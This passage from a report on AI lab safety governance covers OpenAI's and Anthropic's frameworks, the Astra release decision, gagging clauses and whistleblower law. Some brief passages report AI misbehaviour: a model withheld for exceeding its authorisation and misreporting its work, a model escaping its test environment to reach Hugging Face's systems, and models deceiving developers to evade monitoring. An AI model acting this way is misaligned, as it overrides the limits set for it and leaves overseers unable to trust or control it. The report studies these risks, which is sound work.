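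A second rulebook, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dates from May 2026 and was written to comply with Californian and European law. It covers much smaller disasters, starting at about 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from a single incident. Staff must document why a model's remaining risk is acceptable and when that reasoning would stop holding. The framework mostly refers readers back to the *Preparedness Framework* for who decides. But California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation of its own published framework, so a breach can bring a penalty that OpenAI's management does not control.

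### Anthropic's officer and its Trust

Anthropic's equivalent is the Responsible Scaling Policy, first adopted in September 2023. The policy originally sorted safeguards into increasingly strict AI Safety Levels and tied each level to what a model could do. It also created the role of Responsible Scaling Officer to make sure the company followed the policy.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 required the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive to decide jointly whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. This gave the officer more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, because the decision needed his approval. In October 2024 Anthropic had given the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who had helped build the models he now had to assess. He understood the technology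 and was hard to sideline, but the check depended on the judgement of someone with a large stake in the company's success.

Staff can report possible breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously. Anthropic revised its existing reporting and anti-retaliation policy in February 2026 and published the update in March. It says the revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about a possible violation. The informal route may prove the more useful addition, because an engineer who has watched a standard slip gradually, as the shuttle engineers did, may be unsure whether it is a breach and can ask without accusing a colleague. OpenAI also lets any employee raise a suspected breach of its framework. It promises to investigate and to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if the report is substantiated, but it does not promise to publish its findings.

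The Long-Term Benefit Trust is less involved in daily decisions. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, choose their own successors, and elect and remove part of the board. They can therefore replace directors who ignore safety, but not quickly enough to stop a launch planned for next week. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

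Since early 2026 the Trust has also had a part in some individual decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that both the board and the Trust must approve if Anthropic goes ahead with a model partly because its marginal risk is low, meaning that it adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose. An outside check is sensible here because "others are doing it anyway" is the most likely excuse from a company under pressure.

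Some people doubted from the start that the Trust would use its powers. A reader commenting on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* argued that Anthropic's board could lawfully dismiss the chief executive in the public interest, even at great cost to shareholders. A claim that seemed to come from the company's general counsel implied that it could not, and the reader took this as evidence that the Trust would not be a meaningful check in practice. This is weak evidence about the Trust itself, but the worry is fair, because a board that thinks it must protect shareholders will act accordingly.

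| Office | Who appoints it | Advises or decides | Who can overrule it | What it must publish | If its advice is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group (OpenAI) | Chief executive or designate | Advises on release | Chief executive or designate | Nothing itself; staff can request a summary | The launch can go ahead unless the board reverses it |
| Chief executive or designate (OpenAI) | Board appoints the chief executive | Decides | Board | Test results and reasons for major releases | Does not apply |
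| Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI) | Board | Oversees; can delay a release | Unclear from the framework | Nothing under the framework | The board can reverse management's decision |
| Responsible Scaling Officer (Anthropic) | Anthropic | Decided jointly with the chief executive under the 2025 policy | Board | Nothing personally; the company publishes risk reports | The officer can go to the board |
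| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Anthropic) | Its own trustees | Elects part of the board; must approve some decisions based on marginal risk | A supermajority of shareholders can change its powers | No duty in the policy | It can replace the directors it elects |

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks by 2025, but these give less detail about who can delay or stop a model. Google DeepMind's requires a company governance body to accept the safety case, a structured argument that the risk is low enough, before the general release of a model that has reached a dangerous capability level. The company's chief operating officer co-chaired one of the bodies it has used for such reviews, the Responsibility and Safety Council. Meta's framework of February 2025 requires the company to stop development if a model reaches the "critical" risk level and to withhold a model at the "high" level.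 Senior leaders make the decision. xAI's framework of August 2025 relies more on numerical limits, such as a ceiling on how often a model may answer dangerous requests, and assigns individual risks to "risk owners" on its staff. None of the three frameworks specifies in comparable detail who appoints these people or what happens when somebody overrules them.

### The Astra decision

The first real test of OpenAI's Critical threshold came in August 2026. A model reaches that threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maintainers) in many well-protected systems without human help. It also reaches it if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets, given only a general goal.

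The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The 2025 text sets out detailed controls only for the High level. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached that conclusion the night before, and it paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it would revise the framework and described the requirements, which included stronger isolation from the internet and automated monitoring of the model's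 actions and reasoning.

The formal designation followed on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that experts had watched the model find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combine them to run commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws it found in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account. OpenAI nevertheless judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. Two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it released GPT-6 Astra.

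The release at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, with a programme for defenders to follow. The framework lists restricting dangerous capabilities to trusted users as a safeguard, and the Safety Advisory Group may recommend different release conditions instead of a delay, so this outcome fits the rules. The restriction also had a commercial cost. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had warned the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

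The dates, test results and final restrictions are therefore documented, but the decisions that connect them are mostly unknown. OpenAI did not mention the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee in its announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September. Readers therefore cannot tell from them whether the advisory group recommended release at once or asked for more evidence, whether the chief executive followed its advice, or whether any director reviewed the decision. Yet OpenAI's own safety staff take these bodies seriously. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter in which Korbak, Wang and Balesni protested against their dismissal from the company, is addressed to both bodies and to a Mission Advisory Council as the holders of "oversight responsibility for safety".

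It is also debatable whether OpenAI followed the rule to halt development. The company continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and on 28 August, four days before the designation, it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. In OpenAI's favour, the rule lasts only until the company has specified adequate controls, and by late August it had written and applied much stricter ones. But OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. Under that practice, the rule would have applied from 7 August, when many of the controls were still unfinished. OpenAI also did not cite a revised framework or a published Critical standard when it designated Astra.

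OpenAI wrote the new requirements, judged that it had met them and cleared the model, all in less than four weeks. I'd be reading too much into this to call it a breach. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, a large improvement on its predecessor's 59%. The framework requires staff to set a threshold of effectiveness for each safeguard, but OpenAI did not publish the threshold with the result, so nobody outside the company could tell whether 91.5% was a pass.

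Later decisions leave the same gap. On 28 September OpenAI withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said this was because the model did not stay reliably within its authorisation or report accurately enough on its work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. In November the company also rated a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical and released it to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, under the oversight of the board committee, whereas in the 2025 framework the group reviews every deployment the framework covers.

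### Compute, staff and sign-off

A safety team with a good formal position still cannot do its work without computing power to run experiments, enough people to write the reports, and a manager who wants to read them.

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-known example. OpenAI created the team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's leaders, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024. Carrier Management notes that OpenAI disbanded the team that month and moved some of its members to other groups. Fortune reported at the time, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never come close to receiving its promised share and that leadership had repeatedly refused its requests for processors.

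Even without that report, the promise was almost impossible to enforce. OpenAI made it in a public announcement, with no yearly schedule or published accounts, and no office had the job of checking whether the company kept it. Nobody could have shown after six months that the company had broken a four-year promise, because it could still catch up later.

By coincidence, OpenAI gave a similar figure in August 2026, when it estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. This computing power was for ongoing operations, whereas the 2023 promise was for research. If a research team doesn't get its processors, product work continues as usual. But if monitoring is a condition of running a model, the researchers who want to run it have a reason to make sure there is enough computing power for the monitoring. A lab may find it easier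 to keep a safety promise when something its other staff want depends on keeping it.

The same arrangement gave some fairly junior people, at least on paper, the power to stop work. When the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages staff in safety, security and research, who are "expected" to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They are therefore meant to pause if they are unsure, whereas in the release process the chief executive can go ahead while the Safety Advisory Group still has doubts. The power covers training runs, tests and other monitored activity. The word "expected" leaves open what happens to a team that lets a run continue.

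Security requirements can also delay work. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said researchers whose work did not yet meet the new rules could not continue until it did, however long that took. This norm often delays people who have done nothing wrong. They do at least gain by fixing the problem, which isn't true when the burden falls on whoever reports it.

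Reporting lines are easier to change, and the effect is harder for outsiders to see. In spring 2025 OpenAI's head of Preparedness, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left that post to become an intern on a healthcare team. A company spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that OpenAI had brought all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

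Whichever account is right, the 2025 framework would have allowed OpenAI to split up the Preparedness team, provided somebody still wrote the reports. The trial version had assigned duties to that team by name, but the later one refers to "our team" and to the leader of the safety organisation. This is a weakness because the Safety Advisory Group learns about a model largely from those reports. If their authors are too few, too rushed or answerable to someone who needs the launch, the group may approve a model in good faith on the basis of a bad report.

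An evaluator can also delay a normal launch by refusing to call a test complete, because the launch depends on the signed report. This works only if her manager supports her, since leadership can ask someone else to finish the report or decide without the group.

### How the rules change

At OpenAI, the person who makes the final decision on a release also makes the final decision on the rules for releases. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the *Preparedness Framework* and makes a recommendation, which leadership may reject. The 2025 revision added AI self-improvement as a separate category and required more detailed reports on safeguards. It also moved political persuasion from the framework to ordinary usage policies and prioritised continuous testing over safety drills.

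Changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework* get slightly more scrutiny. Several officers can propose them, including the general counsel and the head of Preparedness, and the legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee for oversight. OpenAI must publish them with its reasons within 30 days, so the public may learn of a change after it has taken effect.

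Anthropic made the most disputed change so far. Its staff wrote in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* that the original Responsible Scaling Policy "implicitly requires" the company to pause training temporarily if its models' capabilities grow faster than it can put the necessary safeguards in place. By 2025, the policy allowed interim measures if the full safeguards were late, provided those measures reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

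Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Kaplan told Time that stopping would not have helped anyone, and that with AI advancing so quickly, it made little sense for one company to bind itself while its competitors raced ahead. The argument is that if only the careful developers pause, the careless ones will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable models.

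Anthropic replaced the pledge with more disclosure. It now publishes Risk Reports that estimate the overall danger and the part its own models add, and explain why it chose to continue. GovAI points out that this lets the company signal that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high even while it proceeds. Such candour would be valuable, but it would be strange for an employee to read that the danger was too great and that work would go on as before.

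Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had seen an early draft. He told Time that he understood the change but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. This is the normalisation of deviance again, and it seems to me the stronger side of the dispute, or at least the one Anthropic's reasoning doesn't address. A fixed threshold can be badly placed, but staff can see when a model crosses it. Under the new policy, they have to estimate how large Anthropic's lead is and how much danger its rivals would create without it, and they make these estimates for a company that wants to continue.

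The company's argument also works at any level of danger, as long as a rival is close behind, and the rival can use it too. Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has contained a milder version, which lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Those conditions are worth having, though OpenAI again decides whether it has met them.

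Anthropic has since clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it, but any company has that freedom. An employee who thinks the safeguards are inadequate now has to persuade Anthropic's leaders to stop, whereas under the earlier pledge she could argue that the company had already promised to do so.

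## Contracts and laws that govern speaking out

An employee who cannot persuade a lab's leaders to hold back a model may want to share her concerns with a regulator, a journalist or a researcher elsewhere. Her contract probably forbids most such disclosures. The law overrides the contract only when certain employees report certain dangers to certain recipients, and outside those limits the company may dismiss or sue her.

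### How a contract silences people

Employees sign a confidentiality agreement when they join a lab, promising not to share what they learn at work. These agreements are standard in the technology industry and usually cover the results of failed safety tests as well as the design of models. Employees can still criticise the company using public information, unless they also sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism even when it is true and reveals no secrets. Companies tend to ask for non-disparagement agreements when employees leave, often in return for severance pay.

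Shares make both promises harder to break. Labs pay researchers partly in shares or similar units that vest (become theirs to keep) over several years. A researcher who leaves or loses her job normally forfeits the unvested part, which discourages dissent even without a special clause. She should keep the vested part, but shares in a private company are hard to sell unless the company organises a sale and lets her take part.

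### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former staff to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her finding that even acknowledging the agreement would violate it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, according to a passage of her article that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced.

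Under an OpenAI separation letter, staff with vested units were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them, according to a follow-up article by Vox, partly reposted by the blogger Hasnain. A release of claims is a promise not to sue, but OpenAI's version also included the promise not to criticise the company. In two cases Vox examined, the documents expired after seven days. An employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported.

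Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 after losing trust in its leaders and refused to sign the agreement. He risked equity worth nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). Because he hadn't signed, he was free to discuss the agreement. A colleague who had signed could not even confirm that it existed, which made the practice very hard to detect from outside.

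Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Vox published incorporation documents from April 2023 with Altman's signature, and Kwon had signed the separation letter. Signing made the two executives responsible for the clause even if they hadn't read it. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew, in a court declaration that Fortune (2025) quoted. Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor, and made the declaration in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

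Within days of the Vox reports, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units. It also released them from their non-disparagement terms, unless the company had made the same promise to them. The threat of cancellation could silence people even if OpenAI never carried it out, and Altman's statement that the company had never taken anyone's equity may well be true. The practice ended because of publicity, which depended on someone being willing to risk a fortune.

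Like OpenAI, Anthropic has used non-disparagement terms. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the company had put them in some severance agreements, though it had not tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic was removing the terms because they conflicted with its mission, and that it would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

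### The Right to Warn letter and the securities complaint

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former lab employees published an open letter. Eleven of the signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that employees were among the few people who could hold the labs to account while governments did not oversee them effectively. Ordinary whistleblower law was little help, they wrote, because it concentrates on illegal activity and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

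1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, or retaliate by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as those three bodies, provided they protect trade secrets.
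4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth request is the most contentious because it would sometimes let employees publish confidential material. The signatories agreed that staff should use an adequate anonymous process first once one existed, but wanted them to remain free to go to the public until then.

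In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had also complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that OpenAI's agreements made staff give up their right to a whistleblower reward and get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. An SEC rule forbids companies to impede reports of possible securities violations, and the wording of a contract alone can break it. In 2023, for example, the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over terms in its separation agreements. OpenAI said that its policy protected employees' rights and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

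The SEC route is narrow, however. A dangerous model concerns the SEC mainly if a company has misled investors about it.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the first US state law to address the letter's complaint directly. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives special protection to a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

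A covered employee can report a danger even if nobody has broken a law. But the danger must be "specific and substantial" and come from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

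According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, these limits exclude a cyberattack directed by a human, however large, and hundreds of deaths if they occur separately. A researcher would also find it very hard to estimate whether an accident would kill 40 people or 60. By contrast, New York's whistleblower law covers serious danger to even one person.

Large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, explaining what it has found and done. At least quarterly, it must share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. This could get a warning past a manager who would have suppressed it, and it makes it harder for directors to plead ignorance. But employees need only good faith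 to use the channel, while protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe", a stricter test. An honest employee with weak evidence could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and fired her.

SB 53 also helps employees outside the covered group. It made it illegal for a large developer to breach its own safety framework or make materially misleading statements about following it. California's general labour law already protected reports of illegal conduct, so an engineer in any department can now report these violations to the authorities with that protection.

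Luskin (2025) praised California's AI law for protecting internal reports and making companies tell staff their rights, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments had narrowed who qualified for protection. State officials can fine a company only up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking its own safety framework. Companies are probably deterred more by the risk that the employee will sue and win damages and legal fees.

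### Europe's whistleblower rules and "healthy risk culture"

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in particular fields, and since 2 August 2026 it has applied to the AI Act. It covers employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, as well as relatives who might face retaliation at work. Covering relatives matters in AI because, as the Institute for Law & AI observes, spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in the industry. Whistleblowers can report to their employer first or go straight to an authority. They may go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach poses an imminent danger to the public.

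The EU's whistleblower directive protects only reports about breaches, but it defines breaches broadly enough to include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that arise during development. A reckless training run that California law permits might therefore break European law if the Act covers the model. However, the directive's protection works through the laws and courts of EU member states, and most employees of the largest labs work in the United States. An employee in San Francisco could report to the EU's AI Office, but she would struggle to get a European court to protect her job.

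The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closer than any of these laws to regulating safety culture. The code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. Measure 8.3 of the safety and security chapter commits companies to promote a "healthy risk culture", so that the people responsible for serious risks take a reasoned and balanced approach to them.

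The code lists possible signs of such a culture. Leaders explain the safety framework to staff and allow them to challenge decisions. Staff who assess risks have enough independence and are given incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. Anonymous surveys show that people feel comfortable raising concerns, and the company acts on the reports it receives. The company informs workers of its whistleblower policy every year and does not retaliate against anyone who, on reasonable grounds, gives authorities information about systemic risks.

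The last of these covers risks that break no law. But the code presents the signs as examples, so a company need not satisfy each one, and the code gives a dismissed employee no right to sue. The survey is sensible because staff would know whether it is safe to speak. One weakness, which Edgar Schein's account of culture would predict, is that staff who have stopped noticing a problem will not report discomfort about it.

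### The American bill and labour law

No federal law specifically protects AI employees. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* with support from both parties. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report federal offences involving AI, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, or any failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger. No contract could waive these rights or force a dispute into private arbitration.

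Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has for decades protected government employees who report "substantial and specific" dangers. They give the example of an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model would break out of its test environment and reach the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as happened in July 2026. Under current law it is unclear whether she could safely have told a government body.

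The bill has support but has moved slowly. Senator Chuck Grassley's office announced that 22 groups had written to the chairman of the responsible Senate committee in favour of it. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and in late September Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent. Grassley's bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

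Other federal legislation could weaken California's existing laws. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that a House package including the FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal safety law, would replace state laws on frontier AI. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reported that by 1 December one of the bill's authors was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to displace only weaker state laws.

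The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects "concerted activity", in which employees act together over pay, working conditions or other shared interests at work. It excludes supervisors and independent contractors. Employees do not need a union to be protected, though the Act would also govern the proposals for one at the labs. It may matter to the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, ruled that merely offering employees covered by the Act a severance agreement with a broad ban on criticism can be illegal. A later board could reverse that ruling.

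The Act gives less protection to people who warn of danger to the public. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the board found that it did not protect two nurses who reported excessive heat in a nursing home, because they had acted for the residents and not over their own working conditions. Researchers have a reasonable case if they jointly complain about rushed schedules or a gagging clause, but a much weaker one if they jointly warn that a model could kill strangers, though they could try to argue that the model endangers them too.

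### A worked example: the legal but dangerous training run

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco believes that a training run planned for next week could produce a model that evades human control. She has seen the test results from a smaller model, and her manager has dismissed her concerns. No law forbids the run.

| Rule | Whom she may tell | What she must show | What protects her job |
|---|---|---|---|
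| SB 53, if she is a covered employee | California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate | Reasonable cause to believe that the run poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | A lawsuit, and a temporary court order against retaliation |
| California's general labour law | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | Reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken a law, including SB 53 | A lawsuit |
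| EU directive, if she has the protection of a member state's law | Her employer or an authority; the public in some cases | Reasonable grounds to believe that a breach has happened or is very likely | The employer must prove that it had other grounds for dismissing her |
| EU code of practice | The relevant authorities | Reasonable grounds to believe that her information about a systemic risk is true | Her employer's commitment, if it signed |
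| US labour law | Colleagues, and sometimes outsiders | Joint action over working conditions | The labour board can order reinstatement and back pay |
| Proposed federal Act | A regulator, law enforcement, Congress, or a manager | Reasonable belief that the company is failing to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Reinstatement and double back pay |

She first has to find out whether she is a covered employee. She almost certainly is if her job is to test models for dangerous behaviour, but a court might have to decide if she writes the software that keeps the training run going. If she is covered, she could send the test results to the attorney general that day, explaining how the model might escape control and why this could kill more than 50 people, without having to prove that it will.

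If a company dismissed an employee who had reported a concern, she would have to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, for legitimate reasons unrelated to the report. A judge deciding whether to grant a temporary order must consider whether her treatment would frighten her colleagues into silence. These rules give a plaintiff strong protection, but she would still be suing a very rich company and looking for work in an industry with few large employers.

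A law that protects whistleblowers does not ensure that anyone will act on their reports. A training run that an employee reports as risky might still go ahead. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless somebody has broken a law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

She may do better to compare the plan with the lab's safety framework. If the framework promises a safeguard that the team has skipped, and the lab is a large developer, the company is breaking state law and she can report it whether or not she is a covered employee. This gives labs an awkward incentive to promise less, because fewer promises leave their staff with less to report. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it also removed a promise whose breach an employee could have reported.

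### Contractors, outside researchers and trade secrets

SB 53 protects only employees from retaliation, but labs often hire contractors to attack their models and assess their safety. Outside evaluators are also unprotected, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A lab could end an evaluator's contract after an unwelcome report, which could discourage future evaluators from reporting problems.

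Neither SB 53 nor the proposed federal Act protects an employee who seeks a second opinion by showing confidential results to an independent safety researcher, even one who understands them better than any official. The Right to Warn signatories asked for such an outlet in their second request, which included an independent organisation. Without such an outlet, an employee may have to rely on a regulator who lacks the expertise to judge her warning.

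Trade secrets make this riskier. A 2016 federal law gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to the government or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The employee in the example suspects no violation, so she cannot rely on that immunity and would have to argue that SB 53 protects her. She would be wise to leave out technical details where she could, though this would make her report less convincing.

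### The companies' case for confidentiality

Labs have good reasons to keep some information secret, and letting every employee decide what to release would make them easy to steal from. A trained model is a set of files, and a thief who copied them would get the result of a very expensive training run for almost nothing. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about its AI computing systems to benefit ventures in China. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes a bipartisan proposal to make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report espionage, model theft and insider threats.

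Secrecy can also directly improve safety. Publishing a way around a model's safeguards before the lab has fixed them could help attackers. Staff may be more open about near misses if they trust their colleagues not to publish them.

These reasons justify protecting model files, training methods and unfixed weaknesses, but not keeping all bad news inside the company. William Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, separates trade secrets, which a competitor could use to copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions and safety measures that give no competitive advantage. Some cases will be hard to classify because a safety test can reveal how a model works, but saying that a model failed the test usually reveals very little.

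The case for non-disparagement terms is even weaker, because a confidentiality agreement alone would already require a former employee to protect OpenAI's designs. The lifelong ban on criticism added nothing to the security of those designs. Whistleblowing and security can also support each other. Grassley's bill, for example, would protect an engineer who reported that her lab was guarding its models badly.

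## Ratings, surveys and interviews

Whistleblower laws may protect an engineer who reports a danger, but outsiders can't infer from them whether her colleagues would report one too. Finding out requires asking many people the same questions or comparing many companies by the same standard. So far, researchers have studied what AI labs publish much more thoroughly than they have questioned the labs' staff.

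### Scoring twelve safety frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, made one of the most detailed comparisons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework earned 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for exemplary treatment. Firm promises earned more than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher first scored governance and another scored everything else, then two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

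Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between the median and this combined score was widest in governance, which covers decision-making, audits, board oversight and culture. There the median was 20% and the combined score 75%, so most companies were leaving out promises that a competitor had already put in writing.

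Three of the governance criteria concern culture. For leadership's commitment to managing risk, Anthropic, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 each scored 50%, while Google DeepMind and Meta scored 10%. For risk culture in the narrower sense of whether a company builds awareness of risk into daily work, eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower. Nvidia scored highest, at 75%, partly because it holds regular safety drills and interviews its engineers about early signs of danger.

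Scores for speaking up also varied widely. Anthropic and G42 scored 90% because they let staff report breaches anonymously. Anthropic had also promised not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Microsoft and xAI scored 75%. OpenAI scored 25% because it mentions a whistleblower policy in its framework but doesn't promise there to protect people from retaliation. Stelling and colleagues write that eight companies also scored 10% or lower here, but these five scored higher, so the number can't be more than seven.

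All these scores are based on what companies publish. xAI earned its 50% for leadership partly by writing that it "seriously considers safety and security", which any company could write. It also earned 50% for risk culture because it said it might survey employees about their forecasts for AI, though not about whether they felt able to object to a launch. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do things it doesn't publish, or fail to do what it promised. They point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a summary of a model's abilities and test results), although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

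The scores also depend on which document a company puts its promises in. OpenAI has a separate whistleblower policy, but the scorers read only its framework. Anthropic's scores are for its May 2025 policy, before it dropped its pledge to pause. G42's third place overall should be read with some caution because SaferAI had helped write its framework, as the researchers disclose.

### The AI Safety Index

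The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses broader evidence, including press reports about how companies have treated their staff. The institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training, rated nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas for its July 2026 edition. It collected evidence up to 3 June and sent companies a 35-question survey, with 16 questions about whistleblowing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in the areas they knew best. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

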